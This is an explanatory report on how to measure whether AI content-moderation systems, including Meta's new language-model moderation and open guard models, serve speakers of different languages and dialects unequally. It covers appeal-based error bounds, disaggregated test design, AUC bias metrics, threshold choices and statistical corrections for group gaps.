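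Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the company's moderation systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one of them calling the situation "a mess". They also said that layoffs had cut some teams by half, which makes mistakes harder to correct whatever causes them. Meta rejected the criticism and repeated its test results. The employees are anonymous and gave no error rates, so their testimony is a good reason to ask for error rates by language but weak evidence of how those rates differ.

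Other signs of trouble are also hard to interpret. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise could reflect more wrongful takedowns, or more people knowing where to report them. During Brazil's 2026 election, Meta's automatic translation turned a Portuguese comment calling one candidate a "future prisoner" into "future president". Wallace describes this among the complaints that President Lula's campaign took to court. The error came from a translation tool, so it does not show that the moderation models misread Portuguese.

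The way Meta trains and measures the new systems could also hide errors. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. The models may therefore have the same problem BSR suspected in the earlier Arabic classifiers. heise also reports internal complaints that Meta's performance metrics are inadequate, which the company denies.

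According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company will use AI tools to help measure how much violating content people see. If the moderation model and the measuring tool both miss abuse in Somali slang, for instance, that abuse will stay up and be missing from the statistics.

This evidence does not show that the new systems serve speakers of smaller languages worse than the old ones did. A fair comparison would be with what those users had before, which in Myanmar and Sri Lanka was once a pair of reviewers. A language model that understands Sinhala moderately well could be a large improvement. Small guard models performed close to chance on romanised Hindi, but Meta's models may be far more capable.

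The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the possibility of better moderation in low-resource languages and fewer wrongful removals everywhere. They also warned about sarcasm, coded language and bias, and urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The Oversight Board (2024) had already warned that AI can reinforce existing social biases.

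On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of language models for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks the public for research on low-resource languages, ways to prevent biased results, and methods for testing and auditing the systems. The Board will also draw on early access to Meta's deployment. That access is confidential, so the Board could learn how performance varies by language but not be free to publish the numbers.

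### What appeals and complaints can prove

Platforms already hold millions of appeals and user reports. People who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts a platform removes, so comparing communities by how often their appeals succeed can mislead. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, show what researchers can still prove from such records. Their paper is theoretical and contains no data from the company.

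The argument treats successful appeals as a minimum. If a platform reverses R of its D removals after looking again at the same evidence under the same rules, it has admitted at least R mistakes, however few people appealed. Some reversals may not be real admissions, for example if the platform restored a post out of goodwill. If the share of these is at most ε, then

share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × R ÷ D

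Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, and then reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has broken the promise unless at least 17,000 of those reversals (about 36%) were made for some reason other than a mistaken removal.

User reports similarly reveal only some of the harmful posts a platform misses. If a platform correctly removes a million posts and later admits it wrongly left up another 140,000, its recall can't be higher than 1,000,000 ÷ 1,140,000, or about 88%. It may be much lower, because this count leaves out harmful posts that no one reported.

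The number of posts restored on appeal gives a minimum number of wrongful removals for each group, but that is not enough to compare the groups' error rates. In an invented example, a platform removes 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and 10,000 of the removals in each are wrong. In the first language, 30% of the authors whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 80% of them succeed, so 2,400 removals are reversed. In the second, only 5% appeal, perhaps because the appeal form is not in their language. Reviewers who know the language poorly accept half of those appeals, so 250 removals are reversed. Judging by reversals, the second language appears to have about a tenth of the first one's error rate, although both rates are 10%.

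Agarwal and colleagues state that their method cannot evaluate discrimination. They add that it fails without any visible sign if the automated system, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread the policy in the same way. The same would happen if they all misread a dialect.

Independent appeal bodies avoid some of that problem because they do their own review. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes under the Digital Services Act about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other platforms. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them (about 980), according to Euronews (2026). This rate can't be generalised to all such decisions, because people are more likely to dispute the clearest mistakes. Most of the complaints about hate speech came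 from France, Belgium and Italy, which may reflect where people know of the centre more than where abuse is worst.

The Oversight Board's decisions are even more selective. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, coded 147 decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found no significant difference in outcomes by language. Cases in English more often ended in a quick reversal, while those in other languages more often went to a full panel. Chala stresses that these findings describe only the disputes the Board took up. Meta's error rates could still differ greatly between languages.

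Outsiders can get around the selection problem by submitting material whose correct label they already know. APC describes a 2024 test in which investigators sent Meta 22 ads containing anti-Muslim abuse and calls for violence, in English and four Indian languages. Meta approved 14 at first and three more after small changes that left the message intact. The initial miss rate was 64%, which nobody could have calculated from Meta's published reports. With only 22 ads, this estimate is imprecise, and Meta may review ads differently from ordinary posts. The test also included no matching ads about another religion, so it shows poor protection for Muslims in India but not whether other groups would have been better protected.

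## What an evaluation must measure to detect unequal service

Submitting a few test ads can show that a system misses abuse, but not which communities it serves worse. To learn that, researchers need separate results for each group, and the design of the test affects those results. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) points out that the design also affects the people whose data the test uses.

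### Choosing the communities and the posts

Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers start by identifying the harm they are looking for and who suffers it. This determines whether to sort posts by author or by target. Researchers must also decide how the test will indicate an author's group to the system. Haq and Saldías attribute their chatbot results to safety training that responds to explicit words for a group, so a test that only states identities would not measure how a system treats dialect.

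An evaluation needs sentences written by native speakers and a sample of real posts. Sabadin and colleagues propose pairing each harmful sentence with a harmless one that shares as many words as possible. For example, a message asking a child not to tell their mother about a chat could be harmful from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise. The researchers know of no public dataset with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams. They also want separate categories for harmful posts that contain no offensive words and for posts that mix languages or scripts.

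An evaluation should report results for each category of test sentence separately. HateCheck initially tested four models, which correctly labeled as non-hateful only about 18% to 40% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs, but nearly all of those with harmless swearing. One combined false-positive rate would have hidden the problem with reclaimed slurs.

Real posts are harder to collect because few are harmful. If 2.7% of posts are harmful, as on Bluesky, researchers need about 7,400 random posts from each community to find 200 harmful ones. They can reduce this number by using a model to find posts that are likely to be harmful, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did. Harmful posts are then more common in the sample than on the platform, which researchers can correct for by weighting each post by the inverse of its chance of selection. However, harmful posts that the model fails to identify remain rare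 in the sample and carry large weights, so the estimated miss rate is imprecise.

Earlier moderation can also distort a sample. Suppose a platform's old filter removed many harmless posts in African American English (AAE). The AAE posts still online are those it did not remove, so a new system with the same fault would do well on them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that such selection can invalidate comparisons between groups unless researchers make explicit assumptions about how it happened. A platform could avoid the problem by sampling posts before any filter acts on them.

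### Checking the people who supply the labels

An evaluation should state who labelled the posts, how they relate to the community and how the researchers settled disagreements. It can also test the labellers. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, describe a method that their team at Facebook used, based on signal detection theory. The theory assumes that a labeller weighs the evidence that a post is harmful and says "harmful" when it exceeds a personal threshold, t. The separation, d′, measures how well the labeller can tell harmful posts from harmless ones:

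t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(miss rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In an invented example, labellers wrongly flag 16% of harmless posts in dialect A and miss 16% of harmful ones, which gives t ≈ 1 and d′ ≈ 2. In dialect B they wrongly flag 31% and miss 7%, which gives t ≈ 0.5 and d′ ≈ 2. The equal d′ means that they understand the two dialects equally well, and the lower t means that they need less evidence to flag a post in B, so better instructions might help. A lower d′ in B would instead suggest that the project needs labellers who know the dialect.

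The calculation compares the labellers' answers with correct ones, which Facebook took from experts on its written policy. If the experts misread dialect B in the same way as the labellers, the method will not detect the errors.

### Both error rates at the threshold in use

An evaluation should report the false-positive rate and the miss rate for every group, with the number of posts used to calculate each rate. A raw flag rate cannot replace them, because it also depends on how much of each group's text is harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) raises the same problem for chatbots' refusal rates.

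Even a correctly measured false-positive rate depends on how many of a group's harmless posts are easy to classify. Suppose two groups each write 100 harmless posts that resemble abuse, and a system flags 20 from each. If group A also writes 900 birthday greetings and group B writes 100, and the system flags none of them, the false-positive rates are 2% and 10%. Bakalar and colleagues consider this a reason not to measure fairness with this rate. A better solution is to report the rate separately for posts that resemble abuse, and to keep the overall rate as a measure of how much of each group's harmless speech the system removes.

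An evaluation should use the same threshold as the platform. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of fans of romance games aimed at women, chose the Perspective thresholds that gave the best F1 on its labelled posts. These were 0.28 on the Chinese platform Weibo and 0.20 on Reddit, far below the 0.7 or 0.8 common elsewhere. Choosing the best threshold for each dataset measures what a system could achieve, which may be much better than what users get.

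### Measures that do not depend on a threshold

Error rates alone can't show whether a system ranks posts badly or has an unsuitable threshold. AUC helps because it measures ranking without depending on a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless post in which the harmful post scores higher, with a tie counting as half.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed three versions of AUC for comparing a group's posts with everyone else's, which they call the background:

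- Subgroup AUC compares the group's harmful posts with its own harmless ones.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmful background posts with the group's harmless ones. A low value warns of over-flagging.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background posts with the group's harmful ones. A low value warns of under-protection.

In this invented example, each set has three posts. The harmless background posts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the harmful ones score 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

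| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmless posts | 0.5, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.15, 0.4, 0.55 |
| Scores of harmful posts | 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.4 | 0.35, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Subgroup AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A threshold of 0.45 perfectly separates the harmful background posts from the harmless ones. It also flags every harmless post from group A and misses every harmful post from group B, although within each group the system scores every harmful post above every harmless one. Setting a separate threshold for each of these two groups would fix both errors. No threshold would work for group C, because the system can't reliably tell that group's harmful posts from its harmless ones.

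Borkan and colleagues added two measures, the average equality gaps, which detect smaller shifts in scores. The positive gap is

½ − P(a harmful background post scores higher than a harmful post from the group)

The negative gap does the same for harmless posts. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5 and are zero when neither set tends to score higher. In one of the researchers' simulations, a group's scores were slightly too high, but one threshold could still separate harmful from harmless posts for everyone. All three AUCs were at least 0.99, but both gaps were 0.42. Such a shift may be harmless at one threshold and cause many wrong flags at another. None of the five measures detected a group whose scores were only more spread out, so they can't replace error rates at the threshold in use.

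In the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, subgroup AUC was 0.98 on template sentences with the word "homosexual", but BPSN AUC was only 0.43. A harmless sentence with the word therefore scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 in a later version, which Jigsaw had trained on additional harmless text. The negative gap fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, so harmless sentences with the word still scored much higher than other harmless sentences.

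Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on 450,000 real comments that people had labelled for the identities mentioned. They found larger and more varied bias than on the templates. The later version did better than the earlier one on short comments, where Jigsaw had concentrated its correction, but about the same when comments of all lengths were taken together.

Borkan and colleagues report that pinned AUC, their team's earlier measure, is unreliable when groups have different shares of harmful posts. The audit of five commercial services used pinned AUC for most of its group comparisons, so some of the differences it found may come from the datasets rather than the services.

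Researchers can apply these measures to posts grouped in any way. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), for example, groups posts by whether they contain particular words. To compare dialects, researchers would group posts by the author's language instead.

### Why precision and error rates can't all be equal

A platform might want equal precision, equal false-positive rates and equal miss rates for every group. This is usually impossible when the groups post different shares of harmful content. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classifier:

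FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate)

FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the share of posts that are harmful, and PPV is the precision. The identity follows because, out of N posts, the system correctly flags N × p × (1 − miss rate). Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that number by the N × (1 − p) harmless posts gives the false-positive rate.

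Suppose a system has a precision of 0.7 and misses 20% of harmful posts for each of two groups. If 5% of the first group's posts and 10% of the second's are harmful, the false-positive rate is 1.8% for the first group and 3.8% for the second. A flag is equally likely to be correct for either group, yet a harmless post from the second group is about twice as likely to be flagged.

Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that its false-positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The developer replied that the program's precision was similar for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

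The identity does not justify every gap in moderation. Error rates and precision can both be equal across groups that post equal shares of harmful content, and a more accurate system can shrink the gap even when the shares differ. These shares are also estimated from labels. If annotators mistake harmless African American English (AAE) for abuse, the estimated share p will be too high for AAE, and the resulting false flags will look mathematically unavoidable. Researchers therefore need to check the labels before they use the identity to explain a disparity.

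### Should each group have its own threshold?

*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) describes equalized odds, a well-known standard from Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. It requires equal false-positive and miss rates in all groups, and allows the system to use group membership to achieve them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of how this can work. In it, 50% of cases in group A and 30% in group B are positive (the equivalent of harmful posts). The last row follows from the other figures.

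| | Group A, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| Miss rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Precision | 73% | 69% | 54% |

Lowering B's threshold makes the error rates nearly equal, but almost half of the flags in group B are now wrong.

Bakalar and colleagues argue against equalising error rates by default. They start from the cost of each mistake. If missing a harmful post is c times as bad as removing a harmless one, a platform minimises the total cost by removing posts whose probability of being harmful is above

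1 ÷ (1 + c)

The cut-off is 20% if missing a harmful post is four times as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one, and 91% if a wrong removal is ten times as bad as a miss. The formula does not include the group's share of harmful posts, so groups should face the same cut-off if mistakes are equally harmful to them. Equalising error rates would normally require more leniency towards the group that posts more harassment, as if harassment from that group did less damage.

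They therefore compare how often posts that score just at the threshold are harmful. If 70% of such posts in standard English are harmful, but only 40% of those in AAE, the platform is removing AAE posts on weaker evidence. This test is useful, and easy posts such as birthday greetings do not affect it. But a system that cannot tell harmful posts from harmless ones in a language can still pass. If it gave every post in that language the same low score, no post would score near the threshold and all the abuse would stay up. The miss rate and subgroup AUC would both reveal this failure.

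Separate thresholds are most justified when the same score means different things for different groups. The open toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically gave harmless French sentences a score of 0.03 and harmless Portuguese ones 0.83, so a shared threshold of 0.5 applies very different standards to the two languages. A separate threshold for each language would help apply the same standard of evidence, and the platform would only need to know the post's language. The classifier would still be inaccurate, because its AUC was below 0.65 in every language.

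Dialects are harder because software has to estimate them. An abusive user might imitate a dialect to get a more lenient threshold, and Halevy and colleagues found that their system passed a post mocking Black people in imitation AAE. Leniency can also expose speakers of the dialect to abuse from one another. For religion or class, the platform would need to know or guess which group the author belongs to. Bakalar and colleagues warn that guessing such traits produces many more errors than asking people, probably orders of magnitude more.

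Guesses also distort the measurement of disparities. In an invented example, the true false-positive rates are 6% for group A and 2% for an equally large group B. If a model assigns 20% of each group's authors to the wrong group at random, the measured rates are

A: 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 2% = 5.2%

B: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%

Random errors in the dialect labels shrink the measured gap from 4 points to 2.4. Errors that are not random could also widen it, for instance if a dialect model assigned tweets to African American English (AAE) because they contained the same words that trigger a flag. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies this problem with a method that estimates race from a person's surname and address, and proposes bounds on the size of the distortion. A trustworthy audit of dialect bias would check a sample of the dialect labels with native speakers and report how much the gap changes.

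### How large a gap chance can produce

Random variation produces a difference between the best- and worst-served groups even when a system serves everyone equally, which is a problem for evaluations that use this difference as their headline figure. Sabadin and colleagues simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10%.

| Average gap by chance | 100 posts per group | 200 posts | 400 posts | 800 posts |
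|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups | 3.4 points | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 groups | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 groups | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 groups | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The figure of 9.2 points for ten groups follows from the standard error. With 100 posts, a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or 3 points. The highest and lowest of ten such measurements differ by about 3.1 standard errors on average.

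A permutation test compares the observed gap with what chance would produce:

1. Record whether the system judged each post correctly.
2. Shuffle these results among all the groups, keeping the number of posts in each group the same.
3. Calculate the best-minus-worst gap in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The average gap across the shuffles is the gap expected under equal service. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. If many sentences come from one template, the test must shuffle whole templates, since a system that fails on one sentence will probably fail on its near-copies.

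This is how the test turned out for the two larger guard models in the eleven-language study:

| | Observed gap | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen3Guard: implicit hate missed | 68.6 points | 23.5 | below 0.001 |
| Larger Qwen3Guard: harmless sentences flagged | 11.2 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| PolyGuard: implicit hate missed | 39.3 | 12.7 | below 0.001 |
| PolyGuard: harmless sentences flagged | 12.3 | 12.6 | 0.50 |

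The gaps in protection are real, but the gaps in over-flagging are no larger than chance would produce. This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions, that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic speakers more than almost anyone else. PolyGuard did flag a large share of harmless Arabic sentences, but there is only weak evidence that it over-flagged Arabic more than other languages.

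Sabadin and colleagues also recommend reporting the excess, which is the observed gap minus the gap expected by chance. The excess can be much smaller than the true gap. Suppose a model is tested on 100 posts from each of ten groups, and its true error rate is 10% for nine groups and 20% for the tenth. The observed gap will average about 14.5 points and the gap expected by chance will be about 9.6, so the excess will be about 5 points, although the true gap is 10.

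Each group's own error rate needs a margin of uncertainty as well. The Wilson interval for a measured rate r among n posts is

[ r + z²/2n ± z√( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten errors in 100 posts give an interval from 5.5% to 17.4%. If a system makes no errors on 20 posts, the simplest textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if 20 posts could prove perfection. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

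The bootstrap interval that many researchers would use for the gap between the highest and lowest group rates often missed the true gap in simulations with ten groups. The bootstrap repeatedly draws posts at random from each group's sample, allowing repeats, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. When the true gap was zero, the interval never contained it, because the highest rate minus the lowest can't be negative. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval contained it only 64% to 76% of the time. The original sample already exaggerates the gap, and drawing from it again adds more noise.

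Larger samples reduce all these problems. If most groups have an error rate of 10%, about 200 posts per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Each comparison needs its own sample, so an evaluation covering ten languages, three kinds of content and both error rates would need 12,000 posts to detect 10-point differences and 48,000 to detect 5-point differences.

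### One figure for many groups

The best-minus-worst gap uses only two groups. Another option is the variance of the error rates across all of them, but this is inflated in the same way. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that every summary measure they examined exaggerates disparities, especially when some groups are small. For the variance, the exaggeration has a simple form:

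expected variance of measured rates = true variance + average of rₖ(1 − rₖ)/nₖ

Here rₖ is the true error rate for group k and nₖ is the number of posts from that group. If ten groups each have a true error rate of 10% and 100 posts, their measured error rates will have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, even though the true rates are identical.

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the variance. A bootstrap interval needs a larger correction because resampling adds almost as much noise again. The team, who worked at Twitter, therefore subtract the average of

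2r*ₖ(1 − r*ₖ)/nₖ − r*ₖ(1 − r*ₖ)/nₖ²

from the variance in each resample, where r*ₖ is the rate in that resample. They tested this with 100 simulated groups of 50 people each. When performance truly differed between groups, 95% intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time without correction, 68% with the single correction and 95% with the double one. When all groups were equal, only the double correction worked.

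The choice of method can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues examined a model that predicts people's incomes and found what looked like a clear racial disparity in how many high earners it identified. With the double correction, the interval for the disparity included zero. The model may still have been unfair, because the smallest groups were tiny and an interval that includes zero can also include a serious disparity. Leaving out small groups would narrow the interval, but it would also remove from the evaluation the people most at risk of poor service.

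A variance also doesn't identify the worst-served group. Sabadin and colleagues recommend always reporting that group's error rate and interval, and they recommend the double-corrected variance to researchers who want to summarise all the groups.

### Scoring against people who disagree

All these error rates depend on each post having one correct label. An evaluation can instead compare a model's probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label. Suppose two out of three annotators call a comment sexist, and one model gives it a 70% probability of being sexist while another gives it 99%. Both models are correct by majority vote. A common score, the Manhattan distance, adds the gap between the model's probability and the annotators' share for "sexist" to the same gap for "not sexist". The distance is about 0.07 for the first model and 0.65 for the second, so the first matches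 the annotators much better.

Whether systems are scored against the majority label or the distribution of annotators' votes can change which one looks best. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, in which six annotators labeled each tweet. The team that ranked first against majority labels ranked 14th to 16th against the distribution of votes.

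Bazaid and Zubiaga used their own Arabic data to train small models on the share of annotators who called each comment sexist. Overall performance stayed about the same, but the models' predictions moved closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments and further from them on unanimous ones. Models that predicted each annotator's vote separately did not reliably identify the contested comments either. A platform could not count on such models to decide which posts need a human reviewer.

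The most useful evaluations report each group's error rates separately for posts on which annotators all agreed and posts on which they disagreed. Errors on unanimous posts are hard to excuse, but many apparent errors on contested posts are matters of opinion. For a fair comparison, every group's posts need the same number of annotators, because larger panels are less likely to be unanimous. If each annotator independently has a 20% chance of dissenting, a panel of three is unanimous about half the time and a panel of six only about a quarter of the time.

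### Intersecting groups

Separate results for religion and gender can hide a problem that affects only people with particular combinations of the two. For instance, a system could have a false-positive rate of 15% for Muslim women and non-Muslim men, and 5% for Muslim men and non-Muslim women. If the four groups were equally large, the rate would be 10% for Muslims, non-Muslims, women and men alike.

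Checking combinations of dialect, religion and social class requires many posts. Five dialects, four religions and three social classes make 60 groups, and measuring both error rates with 200 posts per rate in each group would take 24,000 posts. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that ignoring uncertainty leads both to false alarms about small groups and to missed harms in large ones. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) calculates confidence intervals for AUC differently when a group has 50 or fewer cases, because the usual method is unreliable for groups that small.

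*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes measures that count a disparity only if it is statistically significant. This reduces false alarms, but a small, badly served group may count as having no disparity just because researchers found too few of its posts. An evaluation that uses such a measure should also list the groups with too few posts to judge.

### Measuring religion and class without exposing people

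Platforms rarely ask users about their race, religion or sexual orientation, and Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that Facebook sometimes lacked the data to study particular groups. Collecting this data creates a new risk because a list of users' religions could be stolen or misused.

European law restricts the use of sensitive personal data. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 extend the legal basis for using such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm DLA Piper explains that one condition of the new Article 4a is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* stresses that the permission is exceptional.

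Mondaq reports that Europe's data protection authorities supported the proposal's aim but warned against lowering the protection of personal data. The digital rights group EDRi says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards. Social class is not one of the law's special categories, although information about a person's income or education is still personal data.

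Much of the necessary testing requires no information about who wrote a post. To measure how often a system misses anti-Muslim abuse, researchers need to know whom a post attacks, which they can usually tell from the text. Community members can also write test sentences that aren't linked to anyone's account. Researchers need information about authors only when they test whether a system wrongly flags posts by Muslim or working-class people. Volunteers could give their posts and background to an independent research team, much as Twitter users reported their race in a survey. The volunteers would not represent everyone, but the platform would never have to hold the data.

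### What developers publish

According to Sabadin and colleagues, most published safety evaluations give one score per system, sometimes with a table for the largest languages. When researchers report disparities, they usually omit the margin of uncertainty.

Guard models' documentation lists the languages they cover (17 for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard), but these lists are a poor guide to accuracy. PolyGuard's includes Arabic and Hindi, which it handled little better than chance in the eleven-language test. The open toxicity classifier's model card names 14 training languages, which don't include Dutch, Polish or Portuguese. Its average AUC in those three was about 0.61, slightly higher than the 0.57 it averaged in the eight tested languages that it had trained on.

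Commercial services have disclosed less. Of the five that Hartmann and colleagues audited, only two gave a date for their model and only one described the type of model. Without a date or version number, a customer can't tell whether a published error rate still applies. The researchers asked providers for better guidance on thresholds and more openness about their systems' limitations.

For models that read a written policy, the model card should also include the exact policy text used in the test. The wording can change how many posts a model flags, so a false-positive rate for AAE under one policy may not hold under another. Customers who write their own rules would still have to repeat the test with those rules. Shared test sets that communities own and no vendor controls, which Sabadin and colleagues recommend, would make this easier. Part of each set would have to stay private and change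 regularly, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.
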